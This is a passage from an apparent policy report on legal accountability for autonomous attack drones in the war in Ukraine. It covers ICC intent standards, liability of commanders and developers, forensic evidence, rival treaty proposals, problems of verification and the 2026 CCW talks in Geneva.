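The stricter standard may be easier to meet for a campaign than for a single launch. If, hypothetically, one drone in 20 crashed into an occupied building, the chance of at least one such crash would be about 26 percent for a group of six (1 − 0.95⁶) and about 99.4 percent for 100 drones (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The first figure is a serious risk but far from a certainty. An officer who knew the failure rate and kept sending waves of drones into a city would be virtually certain that some would hit occupied buildings. For this reasoning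 to apply, the judges would have to treat the waves as one attack. The prosecutor would also have to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive, or that civilians were themselves the target.

A Ukrainian court might not need this calculation. Ukraine's criminal code recognises indirect intent, where a person foresees a harmful result and does not want it but consciously accepts it. That is close to the standard the ICC rejected. Ukraine is rewriting Article 438 of the code, which covers war crimes. In September 2025 the Government of Ukraine told the ICC's member states that the new version would list specific acts, as the Rome Statute does. Copying the Rome Statute's word "intentionally" could make it harder to convict people for reckless drone launches.

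### Commanders

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or report them for investigation. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent.

A drone cannot commit a crime, so it cannot be the subordinate in such a case. If the launch crew honestly believed that their drone would hit a military fuel depot, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent, so the lower standard does not help the prosecutor. If the crew knew they were attacking an ordinary petrol station, Article 28 applies as usual, regardless of how the drone found the fuel tank.

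Commanders can also be guilty of their own acts, such as ordering an attack. Krikunenko writes that with piloted drones, responsibility may extend beyond the pilot to whoever gave the order to attack certain civilians. In Zaporizhzhia, someone chose petrol stations as targets, possibly more than once. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that a Russian drone struck another petrol station in the city three days later, killing one person and wounding three, but did not explain how that drone was guided. Repeated strikes on the same kind of place would still make it harder for a commander to claim that the first was an accident.

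The ICC has already pursued senior commanders over attacks in which the operators may never have seen the victims. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. Later that year it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. All four cases involve attacks on civilian objects and excessive harm to civilians. The ICC's *Jurisdiction in the general situation* lists three possible grounds for each man's responsibility: committing the crimes with or through others, ordering them, and failing to control subordinates. No trial has tested these allegations. The judges could still find reasonable grounds for the warrants without knowing what a missile's guidance system detected in its last seconds.

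### Developers and suppliers

The developers of an autonomous drone may have more influence over what it attacks than the crew that launches it. If an engineer trained the Molniya's software to find propane tanks, that engineer chose a type of object that is usually civilian. Armies use gas and fuel tanks too, but this choice is still harder to explain than training the software on pictures of battle tanks.

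Under one clause of Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is guilty only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who knew that the army planned to hit civilian petrol stations and built the software to help it do so could be guilty. An engineer who thought the drone would attack military fuel depots probably could not, even if the testing was poor. Another clause covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. It can apply to someone who merely knows that the group intends to commit the crime, so it would work better against an engineer who knew the plan but did not care whether it succeeded.

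Nvidia is much further removed. It told Gizmodo that Jetson Orin modules are "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups" and that it cannot track them after sale. It denies selling them in Russia. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, and that the module was made in March 2025, after Western countries restricted such exports. Ukrainian authorities believe that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. Somebody along that route may have broken export laws, but selling a general-purpose computer is not a war crime unless the seller intends to assist one or knowingly contributes to a group's plan to commit it. The ICC tries only individuals, so it could not prosecute Nvidia itself.

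### Is there a gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of the accountability-gap argument in 2007. If a weapon makes its own choices, its programmers cannot fully predict them, and the commander who deploys it does not control them. It would be unfair to blame either for a death that neither chose, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Gizmodo similarly says that responsibility is hard to assign when these systems go wrong because they are "notoriously opaque".

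Defenders of the existing law reply that someone decided to launch the weapon, and chose the area, the target types and the moment of launch knowing that nobody could intervene afterwards. In many other settings, people are held responsible for risks they choose to create. For example, an owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though the owner did not choose which child.

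The reply is convincing about blame but less so about criminal convictions, because the dog's owner is reckless, and recklessness is probably not enough for a conviction at the ICC. That part of the gap comes from the court's standard of intent, which would also protect a gunner who fired blindly towards a town without being virtually certain of hitting anyone. Autonomous drones may still widen the gap by making reckless launches cheap and common.

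Autonomy worsens the problem of divided knowledge. An engineer may know that the software mistakes water tanks for propane tanks, but not where the army will use it. The launch crew may know that houses near the target have water tanks, but not about the software's mistake. A commander who approves the launch from a list of coordinates may know neither fact. If the drone then hits a house, the army as a whole had enough information to foresee it, but no individual did. With a piloted drone, the pilot would at least see the house.

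Armies can reduce this problem by making one person responsible for knowing both the test results and the area. That person would find it harder to plead ignorance. If an army deliberately splits this knowledge between people, a prosecutor could investigate the officers who arranged it, but would still have to prove what they knew.

If a unit has tested its drone properly, watched the area and launched with good reason, and a sensor then fails in a way that no one could have foreseen, a civilian's death is an accident. Punishing someone for it would be unjust, though the family may still deserve compensation. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the investigators say that a person selected the petrol station, so the possibility of such accidents doesn't show that the law would fail there. The difficulty is finding and convicting that person.

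### Evidence without an operator's video

Pilots and crews choose the targets of most drones that kill Ukrainian civilians. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) counted 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured by all weapons from January to October 2026. That was 63 percent more casualties than in the same months of 2025. In October, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, or 19 percent of the month's casualties. Long-range missiles and drones, which the mission counts together, killed 177 and injured 1,108.

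UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that 89 people were killed and 588 injured near the front in June, most of them by short-range drones. The UN records casualties by type of weapon, not by whether a person or the weapon chose the target. Apart from the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, no published source attributes civilian deaths in Ukraine to a drone that picked its own target, but investigators could easily have missed other such deaths.

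Piloted drones can leave unusually good evidence. Armies often record the pilot's live video and sometimes post it online, and people nearby with the right receiver can pick up an unencrypted signal. The video can show whether the drone followed someone for a while and anything military was nearby. Krikunenko argues that this can help establish what the pilot knew.

Even with this advantage, prosecutions are slow. According to Krikunenko, Ukraine's prosecutor general has reported over 16,000 criminal cases about short-range drone attacks on civilians since the full-scale invasion began. The attacks killed 967 people. T4P, an initiative that documents war crimes in Ukraine, had recorded 4,137 attacks by first-person-view drones by 11 August 2026. In June the Ukrainian security service notified ten drone operators from one Russian regiment that they were suspects, and all ten were charged in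 their absence. Investigators say the operators tracked people in Kherson and directed drones at them, and that the attacks also hit ambulances.

A drone without a link transmits no video, and the explosion may destroy any recording on board. No pilot can testify about the last seconds of the flight, and the launch crew can truthfully say they did not see them.

Recovered hardware could partly replace the missing video. Investigators would want to find:

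- The mission file, with the programmed destination, any boundary and the permitted types of target. This would show what the people who launched the drone had decided, and is probably the most useful item in a trial.
- A log of detections, showing which objects the software noticed, what it labelled them and how sure it was. If it labelled a parked car "propane tank", that would suggest an error by the software.
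- Pictures taken during the flight, which could show whether people were visible.
- The software version and the times at which people changed the files, which might lead to the unit or the engineer responsible.

Some of this evidence may exist. Meduza and The Insider describe terrain images stored on the drone's computer, and Meduza says somebody had loaded them for navigation. Tu.no reports that the drones made images and maps as they flew. If Tu.no is right, investigators may have something close to a pilot's video, at least from the drones that did not explode.

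Experts with a working copy of the software could also run it on video of the approach to the petrol station, changing the light, the angle and the objects in view to find out what it tends to attack. These tests could show that the drone's makers should have expected certain mistakes, though they would not prove what the drone detected on 6 July. They would be useful only if the copy matched the version on that drone.

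Unencrypted data is easy to change as well as read, so a defence lawyer would ask whether Ukraine had altered the code before showing it to journalists. The standard protection is to copy the memory before anyone examines it and calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data changes. If outside experts witness the copying and keep the hash, they can later confirm that the data presented in court is the same. Investigators also need records of who found each drone, where it lay and who handled it. It is not known whether Ukraine has taken these steps for the Molniyas.

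When Russian drones fall in Zaporizhzhia, people who want to investigate them can recover them. Ukrainian drones sent across the front, as in the 2024 test, come down in Russian-held territory, and UN monitors have no access to most of it. Russian authorities reported at least 90 people killed in occupied Ukraine in October, but the UN mission could not verify most of the allegations. If an autonomous Ukrainian drone killed civilians there, outsiders would probably have to choose between Russia's account and Ukraine's.

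### What the International Criminal Court can do

The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide committed anywhere in Ukraine since 21 November 2013. Ukraine was not yet a member then, but it later accepted the court's jurisdiction in two declarations, one for the period of the Maidan protests up to 22 February 2014 and the other for everything from 20 February 2014 onwards. The prosecutor opened the current investigation on 2 March 2022, after member states referred the situation to the court. According to the ICC, the investigation covers crimes by any person, which includes Russians even though Russia is not a member.

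Ukraine deposited its ratification of the Rome Statute on 25 October 2024, and the statute entered into force for it on 1 January 2025, making Ukraine the 125th member (ICC, *International Criminal Court welcomes Ukraine as a new State Party*, 2025). The court's jurisdiction over Ukraine starts more than eleven years earlier, though people sometimes date it from 2025.

The Zaporizhzhia strike is therefore within the court's jurisdiction if it was a war crime, but the court has announced no case about it. The court has no police and generally cannot hold a trial without the accused, and Russia does not hand over suspects. It also leaves cases to national courts that are willing and able to deal with them properly. A Ukrainian trial in the suspect's absence is more likely, though the court could still pursue the commanders who chose the targets.

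Ukraine has limited the International Criminal Court's power to try Ukrainians who launch autonomous drones. When it ratified the Rome Statute, it used Article 124 to refuse the court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes that its own nationals have probably committed. The UN's notice of the ratification reproduces the declaration, which runs until the end of 2031. It does not cover genocide or crimes against humanity, and it does not protect Russians.

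The 2024 test took place before the declaration took effect. Ukraine could argue that its earlier acceptance of jurisdiction was aimed at Russian officials and separatist leaders, since the title of its parliament's 2015 resolution mentions them. But the ICC reads its jurisdiction as covering any person, so it could investigate the 2024 test if there were evidence of a war crime, such as killing soldiers known to be surrendering. By contrast, Ukrainian soldiers who did the same in 2026 would probably answer only to national courts.

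## Are the existing rules enough, or is a new treaty needed?

Governments largely agree that international humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it gives armies clear enough instructions. Under the existing rules, the legality of the 2024 test depends on who was in the area, what the software could recognise and what the commander knew, none of which outsiders know. A treaty could replace some of those questions with a simpler one, such as whether the drone was built to attack people. The case for new rules is strongest where they would simplify the questions in this way. It is weaker for rules about human control, because governments could agree to the same wording but interpret it very differently.

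### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. According to Al-Monitor, its legal expert Laurent Gisel called for bans on those whose effects operators cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people.

A weapon can be inaccurate but still predictable. If a bomb usually lands within 50 metres of its aim point, a commander can plan for that. A drone that kept learning in flight and changed what it treated as a target would be much harder to plan for.

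For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The supervision and shutdown mechanisms that the ICRC already favours would become compulsory.

The ban on targeting people would change the law most. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. A target profile is the pattern that sets off an attack, such as a shape or a heat signature. Without this addition, a manufacturer might argue that its drone attacks only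 rifles or mobile phone signals, and that the people carrying them are incidental.

The ICRC worries that such weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that they would spread. Police might use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

The ban would outlaw some attacks that the law now permits, because soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets. The landmine treaty also prohibits some uses that would otherwise be lawful. In both cases, lawful uses are so hard to separate from unlawful ones that a flat ban protects people better than a case-by-case test. An army that accepted the ban would still have piloted drones, snipers and artillery. It would lose most in places where jamming stops pilots from flying drones by radio and fibre-optic cables cannot reach.

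The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become or cease to be military targets after the weapon is launched. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service.

This restriction would not hinder armies much when they attack buildings. A house that soldiers fire from does not move, so a person can select it as a target before launch. The restriction would matter more for moving vehicles, because both armies in Ukraine use vans and pickup trucks that look civilian. An autonomous drone would not be allowed to attack those vehicles, even if they were full of ammunition.

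### Dignity and the Martens clause

Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want the same ban on targeting people, but they would want it even if the software never made a mistake. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that discussions focused on legal compliance may downplay the broader importance of human control over force.

Campaigners' argument is about dignity. They say a machine treats a human being as data because it matches a pattern without understanding, as a person can, what it means to end a life, an understanding that may lead a person to decide against killing. The American senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar point to NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

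Critics answer that a shell has no conscience either, and that being killed by a soldier acting out of hatred is hardly more dignified. Campaigners can reply that a shell does not select whom to kill and whom to spare. That difference is real, and many people find it disturbing, but it is harder to identify a legal right that it violates. The law protects the dignity of prisoners and the wounded, but it has few rules on how an enemy may kill a soldier who is still fighting, apart from a ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

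Campaigners turn to the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. The CCW has a similar clause in its preamble.

Opinion polls offer some evidence about the public conscience. In a 2018 Ipsos survey, 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But in experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition weakened when they heard that the weapons would protect their own troops or that other countries were developing them. Ukrainians under attack might well answer differently from people in a country at peace.

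Lawyers also disagree about how far the Martens Clause alone can restrict weapons. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapidly changing military technology, but did not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance. The clause is therefore unlikely to outlaw autonomous drones by itself, though it does mean that an army's conduct is not legal merely because no treaty mentions it.

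Supporters of the existing law can also cite the clause. *No New Rules Needed* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that Russia lists it among the rules that make a new treaty unnecessary. The clause is better used as a reason to negotiate a ban than as proof that one already exists.

### Why the United States prefers guidance

The United States argues that the law already requires human judgment where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, it also argues that a fixed standard of control could put an army at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders, operators and those who approve weapons remain accountable in any case.

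The best American argument is that no single standard suits every weapon. A ship attacked by a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond, and its defences fire at plainly hostile objects. A drone circling over a city in search of a target needs much closer supervision, but a rule strict enough for that drone could leave the ship defenceless.

A treaty could address the American objection by setting different rules for different targets and places, roughly as the ICRC proposes. The objection is therefore stronger against a general formula such as "meaningful human control" than against specific limits.

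At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. "Control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon after launch, whereas a commander can finish exercising "judgement" before launch. "Good faith" shifts the focus to whether the commander was honest.

The United States accepts some written prohibitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles on autonomous weapons that it submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others. According to their title, the articles contain prohibitions based on existing humanitarian law. They would mostly spell out what the law already forbids, whereas the ICRC wants to forbid more.

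The US Department of Defense also has its own policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people.

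In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military's adoption of AI, though it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable.

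Congress may put part of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the annual defence bill. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what such judgment would look like. But the bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

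Critics doubt that guidance is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive allows officials to waive some of the senior reviews and leaves key terms ambiguous. A president can also have the directive rewritten in three months, which no single government can do to a treaty. Officials may not follow guidance, either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets, did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. That is not evidence that any of the projects was unlawful, but it weakens the claim that internal rules make outside ones unnecessary.

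The more basic problem is that the directive binds only the United States, not Russia or Ukraine.

Human judgment can also become a formality. Mako and Al-Thani cite reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had recommended as a target, and that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that speed, one officer could process 180 names in an hour, with almost no chance of spotting the 18 or so that were wrong. A treaty that required only human approval would not prevent this, because the officers were formally exercising judgment.

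### Russia's case against new rules

Russia defends the existing law with fewer concessions. In a paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) says it is premature to discuss prohibiting or restricting such weapons before states have agreed on basic terms. It also denies that ethics or human rights law is enough to justify a ban. That position is awkward because Russia also relies on the Martens clause.

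The meaning of "autonomous weapons" is unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about the term. But American officials have applied a working definition since 2012. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also records a provisional consensus, in a group that includes Russia, on describing these weapons as ones that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Governments could improve that wording while they negotiate.

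Russia accepts that people should keep control of military AI, but wants each state to decide how. Its list of acceptable methods includes limits on targets, duration and area, the ability to intervene or switch the system off, and realistic testing. Much of this resembles the ICRC's list. Under the Russian proposal, though, other states would have no standard for judging a government's choice of methods.

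Some countries promote standards for "responsible" military AI that Russia says would leave them free to act while restricting others. This complaint deserves more attention than it usually gets, because powerful states do sometimes write rules that suit their own weapons. But a treaty with the same limits for every country would address that unfairness better than leaving each army to supervise itself.

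The Russian paper also rejects reliability as a subjective concept with no place in the discussion. This argument is hard to take seriously, because the same paper lists reliability among the advantages of AI and recommends more reliable systems as a means of human control. Reliability is also one of the easier ideas in this debate to measure, since engineers can count how often a drone attacks the wrong thing.

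Both sides agree that humanitarian law binds people and states rather than machines. Russia and the United States conclude that the existing rules are enough, because some person is always responsible. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the Geneva talks, told Al-Monitor (2026) that others want new rules to close gaps in accountability. Because the law binds people, commanders cannot blame the drone, but this principle leaves open how much they must know about it and what they must still be able to do after launch.

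### Could machines harm fewer civilians?

If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Both Russia and the United States raise this possibility. A US statement to the Geneva talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), argued that pursuing the technology's opportunities can be as important as minimising its risks.

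The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the most detailed case that autonomous weapons, though imperfect, could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure reach into a coat may shoot out of fear of being killed. A robot can wait another second, because losing it costs only money. It also does not get tired or take revenge for a dead friend. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property when it was not necessary.

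The survey shows room for improvement, but it contains no evidence that robots would do better. Some evidence about highly automated weapons comes from air defence. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three allied airmen. The batteries had a much easier task than a weapon on a battlefield full of people would, because the sky held far fewer objects to confuse and friendly aircraft carried equipment to identify themselves.

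Mako uses casualty figures from Ukraine to rebut the Russian claim. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, a total 120 percent higher than in 2024. But pilots flew most of these drones, so the figures are almost no evidence of how autonomous drones would compare. The same is true of Mako's best example, the fibre-optic drone, which Russian pilots fully controlled when they used it to hunt civilians.

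An autonomous drone that attacked only tanks could not have chased the market vendor in Kherson. But an army that wanted to terrorise a city would install different software, so this protection depends on the intentions of the people in charge.

Robots should also be compared with soldiers who have the help of software, not just with unaided ones. The software that lets a robot recognise an ambulance can also warn a human pilot or abort the attack, while a person still chooses the target. This would provide much of the promised precision without handing the decision to kill to a machine. Full autonomy has a clear advantage only when the pilot is too slow or has lost the link to the drone.

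Current technology gives little support to the optimists. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Small attack drones have to run much simpler models than the ones he was describing.

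A fair comparison of piloted and autonomous drones used in similar places would count the civilians and wounded soldiers each type hits for every lawful target it destroys. Neither army has published such figures.

### What each rule would have changed in the 2024 test

The table assumes that Ukraine had accepted each rule before the test and that Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate.

| Proposed rule | Effect on the 2024 test |
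|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Forbidden outright if the software's targets included people, even with no civilians nearby |
| No unpredictable autonomous weapons | Probably little; a drone that attacks everything is crude but fairly predictable, if the unit knew where it would go |
| Only objects that are military by nature | A recognisable army truck would be allowed; soldiers on foot and civilian-looking vehicles would not |
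| Human control, including a way to deactivate the weapon | Depends on whether an automatic shutdown counts |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | Allowed if the commander had honestly and carefully assessed the area |
| Human control in a form each state chooses | Probably allowed; the unit could point to the designated area and the short battery life |

A ban on targeting people gives the clearest result because it does not depend on what the commander knew. Investigators would need only the drone's target list or good evidence of what it was built to attack. But the ban would not have protected anyone inside the truck.

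Control is much harder to define. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva on 1 September, supports a definition that requires a responsible chain of command able to assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical. The definition also requires limits on targets, time, space and the number of attacks. Only a human may change the target or the mission, and it must be possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

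The ten quadcopters might have met most of these conditions. Somebody chose the area, and no software is reported to have changed the mission. Whether they complied would then depend on how the deactivation requirement is read. If a person must be able to deactivate the drone during flight, flying without a link would have been forbidden. If a timer that disarms the drone after ten minutes is enough, the unit could have complied by adding a few lines of code. If negotiators leave this point vague, each side could claim that the text adopts its position.

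The American memorandum of June 2026 is stricter on this point than the American position in Geneva. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Nobody could do either with the 2024 drones. But the definition covers military AI in general, and the Pentagon may not read it as a ban on weapons without a link to an operator.

The Zaporizhzhia strike, the only reported case of civilian deaths, is a reason to rank a restriction to objects that are military by nature above a ban on targeting people. If investigators are right that the software was looking for propane tanks, the ban would not have covered the strike. The restriction would have, because a gas tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. According to the ICRC, earlier drafts in Geneva contained this restriction, but the draft it reviewed in August no longer did. The restriction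 has also received much less public attention than the ban.

### Could anyone verify a ban?

A semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous one can have the same camera, computer and explosive charge. The only difference may be a software setting that makes the drone wait for a pilot to approve its target. An engineer could turn that setting off on a thousand drones overnight, making them all autonomous weapons. Inspectors who had checked the drones the day before could not have known whether they would still need a pilot's approval.

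A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control, where satellites can detect missile silos and inspectors can count warheads. With drones, it is unclear even what to inspect. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Some of that software may run on a computer far from the drone, where inspectors would not think to look.

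The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, an army would record the video and the operator's decision, keep the record secret, and give an international body only its hash, or digital fingerprint. If another state later complained about an attack, the army could release the record and the body could check it against the fingerprint.

This would help an honest army prove its innocence without revealing its methods in advance, but it would not expose an army that launched autonomous drones and registered nothing. An army would also struggle to keep such records for thousands of cheap drones a day, though if its pilots already record their video, it has most of the material it needs.

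Rules about hardware would be easier to check than rules about software. A treaty could require every armed drone that searches for targets to carry a working receiver for a stop command. Wreckage can reveal a missing antenna, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. But an army could fit an antenna and program the drone to ignore it, so inspecting wreckage would catch careless violations better than deliberate ones.

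Verification has never been a condition for having laws of war. Nobody inspects gunners to check whether they intend to hit a hospital, yet few people think the ban on attacking hospitals is useless. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either, and no army has openly adopted weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which also lacks inspections, and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

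Blinding lasers were a marginal weapon that armies could give up without losing much. Autonomous drones are more tempting, so the Soviet example is more worrying. A treaty without verification could still guide states that intended to comply, but Ukraine would have no assurance that Russia was complying.

### Would states keep the treaty under threat?

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and the other two early in 2026. The governments argued that the threat from Russia had grown and that they could not go without a weapon that Russia, which never joined the treaty, uses freely. Finland had finished destroying its stockpile of about a million mines only ten years earlier.

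Ukraine's case is worse for defenders of the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Ukrainian forces had fired rockets carrying anti-personnel mines around the occupied city of Izium, although Ukraine was a party to the treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no clause allowing suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war is over.

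These events support a serious objection to banning autonomous weapons. The countries most likely to obey a ban may face enemies that don't, and they may leave the treaty as soon as the weapon seems necessary. They could also rearm faster with drones than with mines, because a country that has destroyed its mines has to build new ones, while a country with semi-autonomous drones might need only a software update to make them fully autonomous.

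But the five governments withdrew openly rather than laying mines in secret and denying it. They debated the matter in public, obtained parliamentary approval and waited six months, which gave their neighbours and citizens time to respond. About 160 states stayed in the treaty. Leaving a new CCW protocol would take longer, because a state must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Such clauses can slow down a government that is only worried about its security, but Ukraine's behaviour suggests that they cannot restrain one that believes its survival is at stake.

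Treaties can also affect countries that stay outside them. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the mid-2020s only about a dozen still did. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Yet Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing falling orders and the political climate. Campaigners call this effect stigmatising a weapon. The stigma did not stop the United States from sending Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks in 2023, or Lithuania from leaving the cluster munitions treaty as well in 2025.

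Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to adopt a treaty even if others refuse. Russia would presumably stay out, so such a treaty would give Ukrainian civilians little direct protection from Russian drones. It would mainly influence what its members build, buy and sell. The ICRC (2026) argues that shared rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. If several European armies agreed not to use autonomous drones against people, a Ukrainian manufacturer that hoped to sell to them after the war would have a commercial reason to build drones that require a human decision before attacking, whether or not Ukraine had signed.

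## What did the UN expert talks agree on by September 2026?

On 5 September 2026, after twelve years of talks, the parties to the CCW agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems and a set of principles for using them. The principles are not binding, and most restate existing humanitarian law. The parties left the decision on whether to negotiate a treaty to the Review Conference in November.

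### From informal meetings to a draft

Governments held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's name is slightly misleading, because any party to the CCW can take part and most of the "experts" are diplomats who speak for their governments, advised by lawyers and military officers.

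In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept principles this general, but they could not agree on what to do next. The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 (GGE on LAWS, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). Many governments hoped it would launch treaty negotiations, but Russia, the United States, India and a few others resisted, and the conference only extended the talks.

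The group made more progress in 2023, when it agreed that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) explains. It also sketched a two-tier approach of prohibiting weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and regulating the rest, for example by limiting their targets and the area they search. The CCW's protocol on mines already does both, banning anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find and restricting where and how armies may lay other mines.

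In November 2023 the parties told the group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open what kind of instrument it would be. The wording is a compromise. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could help draft the elements without agreeing to one. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), but it needed all its sessions.

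The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a single draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. This "rolling text" gave delegations something specific to argue about. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years and had also held many informal meetings, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

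Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the version of 18 December 2025 was the basis for the March 2026 session, where Belgium warned delegations against a "consensus spree" of deleting every paragraph that anyone disliked. The chair circulated another version on 5 June and turned it into a draft report on 7 July, according to the document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

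The final session began on 31 August. On Thursday, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a heavily revised draft. On Friday evening he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight and still count as the same day. This is why In den Bosch dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates the end of the meeting to 5 September.

The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That number is the CCW's entire membership, but consensus means only that no party present objected. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, 85 parties took part.

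### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system?

Under the December draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines one or more weapons with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of the target. Diplomats call this description a "characterisation" so that they can still change it in later negotiations.

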